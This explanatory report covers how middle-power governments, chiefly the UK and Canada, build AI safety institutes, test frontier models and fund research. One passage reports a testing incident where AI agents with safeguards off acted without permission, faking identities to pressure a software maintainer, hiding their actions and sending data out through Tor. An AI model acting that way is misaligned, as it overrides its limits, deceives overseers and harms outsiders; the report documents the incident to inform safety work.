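# How middle powers work with industry and researchers on AI safety: institutional models and lessons

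## What is a middle power in AI, and why does its government need companies and researchers?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI models, and people everywhere use them. Governments elsewhere have to guard against the risks (criminal or military misuse, accidents, models that escape human control) even though they do not own the models and mostly cannot command the companies that make them. Since 2023, several of these governments have set up public bodies that test advanced AI, pay for safety research and share findings abroad. Nearly all of this work depends on cooperation, because companies give access to their models by agreement and much of the testing expertise is outside government.

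In AI, a middle power is a country with significant research, economic or diplomatic influence that does not lead in building the most advanced systems. The term covers the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, France, India and Australia, but not the United States or China. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, like Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

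### Who counts as a middle power

The term "middle power" comes from diplomacy, where it has never had a fixed definition. Some scholars rank states by economic and military strength, while others look at behaviour, especially whether a state works through coalitions and international bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise definition for AI. An AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or rules still give it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. The paper identifies frontier developers using a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, taken from a Californian law. France and Canada are the borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere, respectively, train models that can do a wide range of tasks, but outside estimates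 put both companies below the threshold. The resulting list also includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, which older definitions based on wealth would leave out.

Politicians also use the term. In *Davos 2026*, Canada's prime minister, Carney (2026), urged middle powers to act together, and said that Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the great powers and the giant cloud companies). Three months later, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Britain's technology secretary, Kendall (2026), included her own country when she called for closer work with "other so-called middle power nations". Funders use the term too. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals due in October 2026, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on what such countries can do, and listed independent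 testing among their possible roles.

Britain may look out of place here, since its nuclear weapons and permanent seat on the UN Security Council lead many scholars to class it as a great power. In AI the measure is scale. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from a London defence think tank, groups the UK with Canada as countries that lack the resources to keep pace with the two leaders. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives a sense of the distance: private investment in AI in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and capital spending by five American technology companies was on course to pass $700 billion in 2026. A high rank does not close that gap. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses an index of national AI capacity on which Singapore comes third in the world and the UK fourth, and Chatham House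 still files both under middle powers. (Google DeepMind does have its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, Alphabet.)

India's government is less willing to accept a place below the top. When the head of the International Monetary Fund put India in a "second category" of AI economies in January 2026, the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, answered that the country was "clearly in the first", according to Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung*. He cited a Stanford ranking that places India third for AI talent and preparedness. India's status is also disputed outside AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, promoted India from middle to "major" power in its 2025 index of influence in Asia, though Telangana Today's *India attains 'major power' status in Asia Power Index 2025* reports that its score rose from 38.1 to 40,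 exactly the threshold. Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy think tank, published the view that the middle-power label no longer captures the country's status, while India's World's *India Needs a Grand Strategy Grounded in Honesty and Reality*, an essay in a debate series, calls India "essentially a middle power" with larger ambitions.

Schwab et al. and Chatham House both count India as a middle power. That seems right for AI safety, whatever India's general standing. No frontier developer is based there, so the Indian government, like those of Britain and Australia, has to find ways to check models that foreign companies build.

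### What companies, researchers and governments each hold

Schwab and colleagues write that each of these states must govern models from companies it "cannot license or tax". The company has the model, the record of what went into training it, and the results of its own safety tests. Outsiders can study a closed model in depth only if the company lets them. Researchers in universities, non-profit organisations and specialist firms know how to design a test that measures what it is supposed to measure. Governments have legal authority, classified knowledge and public money.

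Governments, companies and researchers need one another. A company cannot see the intelligence that would show which of its model's abilities matter to a weapons programme, and its own claims that a model is safe or dangerous carry limited weight. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could discover unknown flaws in software, the British institute tested and confirmed the claim, according to Kendall. Researchers can study only what is already public unless a company consents to give them more. Governments are short of staff because AI companies can pay the same engineers far more. The OECD's mid-2024 overview, *AI Safety Institutes*, notes that the British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be closer to the people it hoped to hire.

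Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. It needs an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

The company has to supply the model, preferably early enough for the test results to affect the release. Permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release is called pre-deployment access. The kind of access matters about as much as the timing. Companies usually tune a model before selling it, which means training it further so that, among other things, it refuses dangerous requests. If testers see only the tuned version and it refuses to answer, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to reveal it, and a determined user who gets round the safeguards will be able to obtain any knowledge it has. Testers therefore also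 want the version from before tuning. The OECD overview distinguishes between access to these two versions, and between black-box access, where testers send questions and read answers, and white-box access, where they can also examine the model's inner workings. It would also help if the company disclosed its training data, because testers would interpret a low score differently if they knew the developer had removed papers on dangerous viruses before training.

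The researchers work out how to measure a vague worry. They might recruit two groups of people with similar scientific training, give one group the model and the other an ordinary search engine, and set both the same harmless planning tasks, chosen to be about as difficult as the dangerous ones. Specialists then mark the results without knowing who had the model. Testers call the difference between the groups' results uplift. Someone also has to push the model as hard as a capable attacker would, with good prompts and the right software tools, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is.

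Government specialists may know at which steps most people who try to make a weapon fail. The company and the researchers don't know this, and the specialists keep it secret for good reason. Without the specialists' help, the researchers could spend months measuring biology that any student can look up. The OECD overview says more generally that only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information may be able to run some national-security tests. The government also pays for the work and must decide what to do if the uplift turns out to be large.

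Another reason these tests need competent people is that they can go wrong. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the British institute and two frontier developers published accounts of capability tests in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own through software) acted without permission against real systems and people. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

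A company's willingness to provide access may not be enough. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, according to Winter-Levy (2026) in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Brookings adds that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. A middle power's access to a frontier model can therefore depend on a government with which its testers have no agreement, and how much middle powers can do about that is disputed.

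### What an AI safety institute does

Most governments that wanted to work with both companies and researchers did so through an AI safety institute, a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI, does or funds safety research and advises government, usually without power to compel companies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) applies the term "first wave" to the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three are technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. According to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation*, Araujo, Fort and Guest also claim that the institute is the first kind of AI governance body that different governments have adopted in a similar form. This similarity makes it possible to compare countries.

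The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* gives the standard description of an AI safety institute's job, which has three parts. The institute evaluates advanced models before and after deployment, including for harmful capabilities. It advances foundational research through its own staff and by supporting outside researchers. It also sets up channels for policymakers, companies, academics and foreign partners to exchange information.

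Unlike an AI safety institute, a regulator can demand documents, impose duties and punish. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act but has also taken on an institute's tasks. According to *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, the law lets the AI Office investigate breaches, require companies to hand over records of training and testing, and restrict or recall a model that poses a serious systemic risk. The same piece points out that a Canadian institute that wanted to evaluate models would need large AI companies to agree to share them.

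It is unclear whether one body can do both jobs well. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a Centre for Future Generations brief from about September 2024, suggests that a body that enforces the law may find it harder to win companies' trust. Its evidence is mostly about hiring. The AI Office had not appointed a head for its safety unit more than a hundred days after its launch, whereas within 81 days the British institute had recruited people with more than fifty years of combined experience at frontier developers. The difference may reflect European recruitment rules more than trust.

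### From Bletchley Park to the Network

The British prime minister announced the first of these institutes on 26 October 2023, a week before the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute took over from a temporary government taskforce. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), the responsible minister, Donelan, described the institute as the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest.

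Those at the summit agreed to aim to build public capacity for testing. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reported that governments would work alongside companies on tests before and after deployment. The United States announced its own institute the same month. In a statement attached to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the American commerce secretary promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". Japan followed in February 2024, then Canada and the European Union.

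At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments. According to the Centre for Future Generations brief, the companies and participating countries also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. A threshold marks the point at which a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" unless the developer added safeguards. The parties had not yet worked out where to set the thresholds or how to measure whether a model had crossed one. The brief described this as an open technical problem with a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, which gave the institutes a practical task. The commitments were not legally binding, so a company that fell short risked little more than embarrassment.

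Ten countries and the European Union also agreed in Seoul to link their institutes in a network. South Korea and Singapore presented their institutes at the same summit, and Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* records similar announcements from Australia, France and Kenya. The network's first meeting, for technical experts from nine countries and the EU, took place in San Francisco in November 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a think-tank paper written for that meeting, noted that the founding statement from Seoul set no specific goals. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

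The summits after Seoul, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, dropped "safety" from their titles. In *India AI Impact Summit*, Mahapatra (2026) interprets this as a change in what governments and firms cared about. Countries that joined late were therefore building institutes as safety, the concern that had led to the first ones, was ceasing to be the top priority.

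### The choices every country faced

Agreement on the three functions left other questions open, including where to put the body. Britain created a new organisation inside its science ministry and meant it to run like a start-up. Japan set one up under its Information-technology Promotion Agency. Singapore gave the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and France to a national computer-science institute and the national measurement laboratory. In its brief, the Centre for Future Generations expected new bodies to move faster and adapted ones to benefit from established procedures. Singapore is a partial exception, because it had already tested a frontier model for weaknesses by the time the brief appeared.

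Governments also had to decide whether to test models in-house or pay others to do research. The choice depends partly on budget. The British institute started with more than £100 million, while Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and a team that can examine the newest models is expensive to hire and hard to keep. Grants to universities stretch a small budget further. But a government without its own testers may struggle to judge the results it has paid for, or to respond quickly when a company offers a model for testing at short notice. The OECD overview raised the possibility that countries could specialise by region or type of risk, so that none has to cover everything.

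Access to companies' models was harder to get, because a government could not obtain it just by deciding to. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, but if it is right, newcomers face a circular problem, because companies open their models to skilled testers, and testers gain skill by working on those models. A country can try to get around this by signing an agreement with a company, offering something else the company wants, such as a large market or useful data, or passing a law.

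The last of these leads to a choice that most governments put off, which is whether to give the institute or another body legal powers. After Labour won the 2024 British election on a promise of binding rules for the companies that make the most advanced models, the Centre for Future Generations wrote in its brief that such rules might sour the institute's relations with developers, or might stop developers from backing out of their promises. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings, and that at the end of July 2026 no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required any model developer to evaluate its models.

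## How did the United Kingdom build a state laboratory that companies open their models to?

The British institute has no legal power over any company, but companies have let it test models before release and switch off the filters that stop ordinary users from misusing the models. In return, it can offer skilled testers and a connection to the security services, both of which date back to a taskforce that lasted about half a year.

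### A start-up inside a ministry

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. It based the taskforce on the small team that had quickly bought Covid vaccines. In June ministers chose a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, as chair. By September the group had a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and an advisory board that included both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

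Hogarth and his team stayed on when the AI Safety Institute replaced the taskforce that autumn. The institute, still known as AISI, is a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no law of its own behind it, which made it quick to set up but also means that a minister can change its purpose in a speech, as one did in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving AISI the power to demand models would take legislation.

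The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It pays less than the companies do, so it recruits by offering computing power, priority access to the best models and start-up working methods. Newcomers need skilled staff to get access to models, but they also need that access to attract skilled staff. Britain overcame this problem with money and an early start. By December 2025 the institute had the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

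The institute's leaders also have direct access to the prime minister. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, a newer body than the 2023 taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The institute could only advise ministers and companies to act on this.

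### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

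The change brought new work and new partners. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, which the institute would run with the Home Office, the interior ministry. eWeek lists the other partners as the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks.

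In 2023 ministers wanted the institute to look at every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The 2025 announcement narrowed that remit, stating that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle played down the new name, saying the institute's work "won't change". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quoted him but observed that "safety" covers more than "security", including misinformation and the effects of AI on society. In his statement to Parliament, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle tied the institute to economic policy, saying that the government's plans for growth through AI would fail unless it dealt with the risks.

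Critics saw a bigger shift. AI Now, an American research institute that studies the power of technology companies, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, just as the big AI companies were moving into the same business. It also warned that the models have security weaknesses of their own. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a shift from making AI reliable and ethical to fighting crimes committed with it.

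The institute's later work counts against Thian's reading. It still lists alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and control (keeping them in check if they don't) among its research areas, and neither is about fighting crime. It also continued to study political persuasion, which is close to the social harms in the 2023 remit. But it has clearly dropped bias. AI Now's concern is harder to assess because work with a defence laboratory rarely becomes public.

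### One test, step by step

On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results of a hacking test on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This example shows most of what such a test involves.

AISI first needs the company's consent. Developers normally fit a model with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, explains that developers treat the institute as a trusted partner and allow it to disable these filters. The OpenAI models in the December test had their cyber safeguards off.

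The testers also need tasks hard enough to separate one model from another. The institute started with capture-the-flag puzzles from public hacking competitions, in which a player breaks into a machine to find a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were no longer enough because they were too simple and unrealistic, and hardly any included defences that detect intruders. The institute still uses short exercises, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a set of 95, in four tiers of difficulty, in spring 2026. But it now relies more on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into from start to finish.

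The ranges don't stay useful for long. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC.

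Zero Energy is the hardest range so far. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has three separate parts, for office work, administration and research, each with its own system of user accounts. It signs or encrypts internal traffic, reserves a machine for administrators and runs protective software on its computers. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to follow. They planted no such route in Zero Energy, so a model could get through only by finding its own.

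The model starts without an account or password, on a machine with common hacking tools and a network connection. It must gain control of the research section and prove it by obtaining a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password. The testers give it only that objective, and it works alone for many hours, typing commands and reading the output. They repeat the test because a single run could succeed or fail by luck.

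GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute ran for comparison, failed every time.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
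| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The two models succeeded by guessing how the protected services worked, running experiments to check those guesses, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in any earlier range.

Unlike many real companies' networks, however, Zero Energy's had nobody watching it or responding to the attack. The testers had also turned off a Windows feature that guards stored passwords, because it worked badly on the range's virtual machines. The biggest problem was a mistake in the router's settings, which let the models pose as computers inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can get from a foothold to full control of a well-secured network, but weaker evidence that they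 could gain the foothold. The router mistake does not fully explain the models' success, since GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress on the same range.

In the last step, the institute reports to the company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on the ministry's annual report, write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. That count gives little idea of how serious the flaws were or what the companies did about them. In the December case, the institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

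The institute publishes more detail on some tests than on others. For Zero Energy, it released both a summary (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026) and a technical report with the costs, the range's design and a long list of caveats. The NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The test drew on one company for the models, a second company for help with the range, and a security agency for knowledge of how to defend networks, but universities had no visible part in it.

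### The test that reached real people

The institute's worst failure also came from trying to make a test realistic. In July 2026 its staff were comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. They had turned off the companies' filters and given the models internet access, because a human attacker would have that access too.

On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It had set up fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, and when someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and the institute has found no resulting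 harm.

Investigators later counted nineteen unauthorised actions, seventeen by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. That implies Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. The runs influenced one another, so that share is not a general rate. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

The testers had made this more likely. In some runs the prompt wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the rules, and the testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Yet some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its monitoring detected the traffic only afterwards because nobody had built a system to watch the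 test as it ran.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation around the start of October, after staff, with NCSC support, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how they design tests. By then it was also testing whether models make unauthorised attacks. An evaluation published on 28 September found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made such attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

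A laboratory that tests the most capable models with their safeguards off takes on some of the danger it measures, so a government that wants one has to pay for containment as well as testers. The institute did publish its own mistakes in detail, which makes its other results easier to trust.

### Results that need no special access

In September 2026, the US government interfered with foreign access to frontier models for a second time. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, and the testers regained access after 17 days, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models again by 12 October.

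The institute needs no company's permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on hacking tasks, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months before. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It gives a government a rough idea of how long it has to prepare before similar abilities appear in open models, whose safeguards users can remove. But the institute warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made.

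Studies of persuasion depend more on large numbers of volunteers than on secret information, and the institute's main partner for them has been the University of Oxford. The institute worked with the university's Oxford Internet Institute to study how chatbots change political opinions and what makes them effective. *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025) announced the results when the journal *Science* published them.

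That left open whether AI could beat skilled persuaders with a strong incentive to win. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

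The donations are the most convincing part, because giving money away takes more commitment than telling a researcher that you have changed your mind. However, the conversations took place in writing, and canvassers are used to talking to people on the doorstep or by telephone. The paper's first version, in June, had the broader title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the November version added the words about text-based dialogue. In this study, the institute and Oxford contributed expertise in running large experiments on people, while companies were involved as builders of the technology being tested.

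### Software and money for outside researchers

The institute's most widely used product may be Inspect, a free software toolkit for writing and running evaluations, which it released in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that puts each task to the model and controls which tools the model may use, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can run the same tasks on a different model, or change the tools and keep the marking scheme. Another laboratory can then repeat the test without rebuilding it.

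Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, now use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They want it to become the standard tool for assurance, in which someone other than the builder checks that an AI product meets stated requirements. Under their plan, the institute would help set the requirements, and Britain's accreditation service would certify private firms that met them. This would take the institute beyond research, and they accept that ministers would have to widen its mandate. Free software gives a country with few frontier models of its own influence at low cost, because other organisations' tests come to depend on British design choices.

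The institute also funds research. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI's wider effects. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, followed in July 2025. It funds alignment research, including work on systems too capable for people to check directly. This work addresses the gap that the institute's directors described to the prime minister, which is that testers can often show that a model is dangerous, but nobody can yet show that a much stronger one would be safe.

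The Alignment Project began with £15 million from an unusual mix of backers, including British public research funders, the Canadian institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. Amazon also offered computing time, which matters because academics often cannot afford to run experiments on large models. The institute invited proposals from well beyond existing AI safety groups, in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, because it believed that some of the hard problems resemble ones that other disciplines have studied for decades. For example, theoretical computer scientists have long studied how a weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger party. The project's expert advisory board included Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

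By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had reached £27 million, and the first round of grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million and said the money would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted, without influencing which ones were chosen. This design lets a company enlarge the fund without choosing the research, but the institute still shares a budget with firms whose models it tests.

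Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should not become a research funder. They argue that its technical staff are its scarcest asset and should do work that no other body can. This is a fair argument about routine grants, which a research council could manage. It is less persuasive for alignment, where choosing well requires people who know how the newest models behave, and few other public bodies have them.

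## What does Canada gain by funding safety research through an independent body?

Canada gave more than half of its first C$50 million to an outside organisation that funds university scientists. Canada had many respected AI researchers but less money than Britain, which hired its own testers first and added research grants later.

### Who runs what

The Canadian government announced its AI Safety Institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024. The innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, leads the institute and has an office for policy and international work. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, runs projects that the government chooses. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, gave cybersecurity and national security as examples of the government's priorities. The Canadian Institute for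 Advanced Research (CIFAR) received C$27 million to fund projects that researchers propose.

CIFAR, a charity with decades of experience in bringing scientists together, has been the government's partner in the national AI strategy since 2017. That strategy created three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. It had cost about C$742 million by June 2026, according to *Question Period Note* (2026), a ministerial briefing from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Most of what the safety programme needed therefore already existed, including the researchers and people who knew how to run a grant competition.

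CIFAR's independence has limits. The ministry funds this work, and CIFAR (2024) said at the launch that its research would support priorities identified by the institute. Academics are in charge within those priorities. The programme's directors are Catherine Régis, a health law specialist at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. They sit on a research council with nine others from CIFAR, the three national institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia.

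All ten teams that won the first grants included at least one researcher from Mila, Vector or Amii. This may simply reflect where Canada's AI researchers work, but a programme that draws both its advisers and its grant holders from three institutes could easily miss ideas from elsewhere. The British fund, by comparison, deliberately looked for people outside the usual groups.

### What the grants paid for

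CIFAR has used several kinds of grant:

| Grant | Announced | Projects | Size of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | up to C$700,000 over two or three years |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second |

CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). The Catalyst Grants and Solution Networks account for all of that amount, which is about 9% of CIFAR's C$27 million. CIFAR announced more than C$1 million in further awards in March 2026.

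One Catalyst Grant went to CIPHER, a tool for detecting foreign interference in politics. Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are combining AI that can analyse several kinds of media with the judgement of experts. Once they have trained the system, they plan to give it to civil society groups around the world to help them find and counter organised disinformation.

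Another grant supports Alán Aspuru-Guzik's work at the University of Toronto on self-driving chemistry laboratories, where machines run experiments with little human help. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes a design in which a physical recorder, modelled on an aircraft's black box, would record events in the laboratory. Several AI agents would oversee safety, and a "digital twin", a computer model of the laboratory, would help monitor conditions inside it.

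Neither project has much to do with testing frontier models. The four projects in the British-led Alignment Project come closer. Canada's share of the fund is C$1 million, and Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the researchers also get computing resources and expert support. They work on game theory for groups of AI agents, on whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to misbehave, and on using simulated physics data to study how models learn.

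The fourth project, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, addresses failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of almost one in 300. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and a popular chatbot may answer that many questions within hours. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events, so that testers can estimate these rates without running millions of tests.

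It is harder to say what the programme has discovered. Most of the grants were only seven months old when CIFAR published its review of 2025, so it was too early to expect many results. CIFAR counted 12 projects and more than 55 experts, which are measures of activity. It also highlighted a Vector Institute study of the accuracy and reliability of 11 leading AI models, and work at Mila on protecting vulnerable people who use companion chatbots. CIPHER was still in development.

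### What the government's own stream has produced

The National Research Council had started 13 projects by late 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). They cover deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents and new tests for AI models. The council also takes part in joint testing with other countries' institutes.

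In July 2026, twenty months after its launch, the institute published its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The post, part of a series by members of the Network, gives practical guidance to anyone who tests AI models. In it, the institute asks evaluators to report each test's purpose and method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty in the results and any ties to the developer.

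In a worked example from the advice on uncertainty, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but a user wants to know how well it would do on other, similar questions. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in which questions were on the test, runs from 74% to 89%. If a second model scores 87, the same calculation gives roughly 79% to 92%. These ranges overlap so much that the second model may be no better than the first. Comparing the models question by question would be a more sensitive check if both answered the same set, but the warning is sound. Companies often advertise smaller differences than this as progress.

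The guidance also covers what to keep secret. Evaluators should not publish questions that contain instructions for making weapons, or methods for getting round a model's safeguards. They should also hold back a large share of ordinary test questions, because a developer could train its next model on them (deliberately or by accident) and the test would then measure memory. The institute proposes three levels of disclosure:

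- The public gets enough to understand the result, without details that would help someone misuse the model.
- Governments and other trusted bodies can see more sensitive material under suitable controls.
- The developer gets detailed findings, including the weaknesses it needs to fix.

AISI described the post as "a case for maximum transparency", although a good part of it is about what to withhold. A small institute that relies on other people's tests would benefit from the advice, because it cannot judge a result without knowing how the tester got it. But the advice is about reporting evaluations, and Britain had by then been publishing its own evaluations of frontier models for some time.

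### Quick to start, short of money and access

Canada's approach was fast. CIFAR closed its first call for proposals on 27 February 2025 and announced the ten winners on 4 June, less than seven months after the government created the institute. Each Catalyst Grant could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, so the money also brought new people into the field.

Researchers also have more freedom than civil servants. They choose their own questions. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme generally makes its work public and its software open source. Outsiders can therefore check it. A university team with no agreement to protect may also find it easier to publish results that embarrass a company, though nothing the programme has published so far has really tested this.

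The grants are small, however. Each Canadian project in the Alignment Project receives less than a tenth of the £1 million that applicants to the wider fund could request. Lowey contrasts the programme's C$27 million with Amazon's plan to spend about US$25 billion a quarter on capital projects in 2025, mostly for AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend the C$27 million in under two hours. Papernot said that even the C$2 billion the government had promised for computing power was "really just keeping us afloat".

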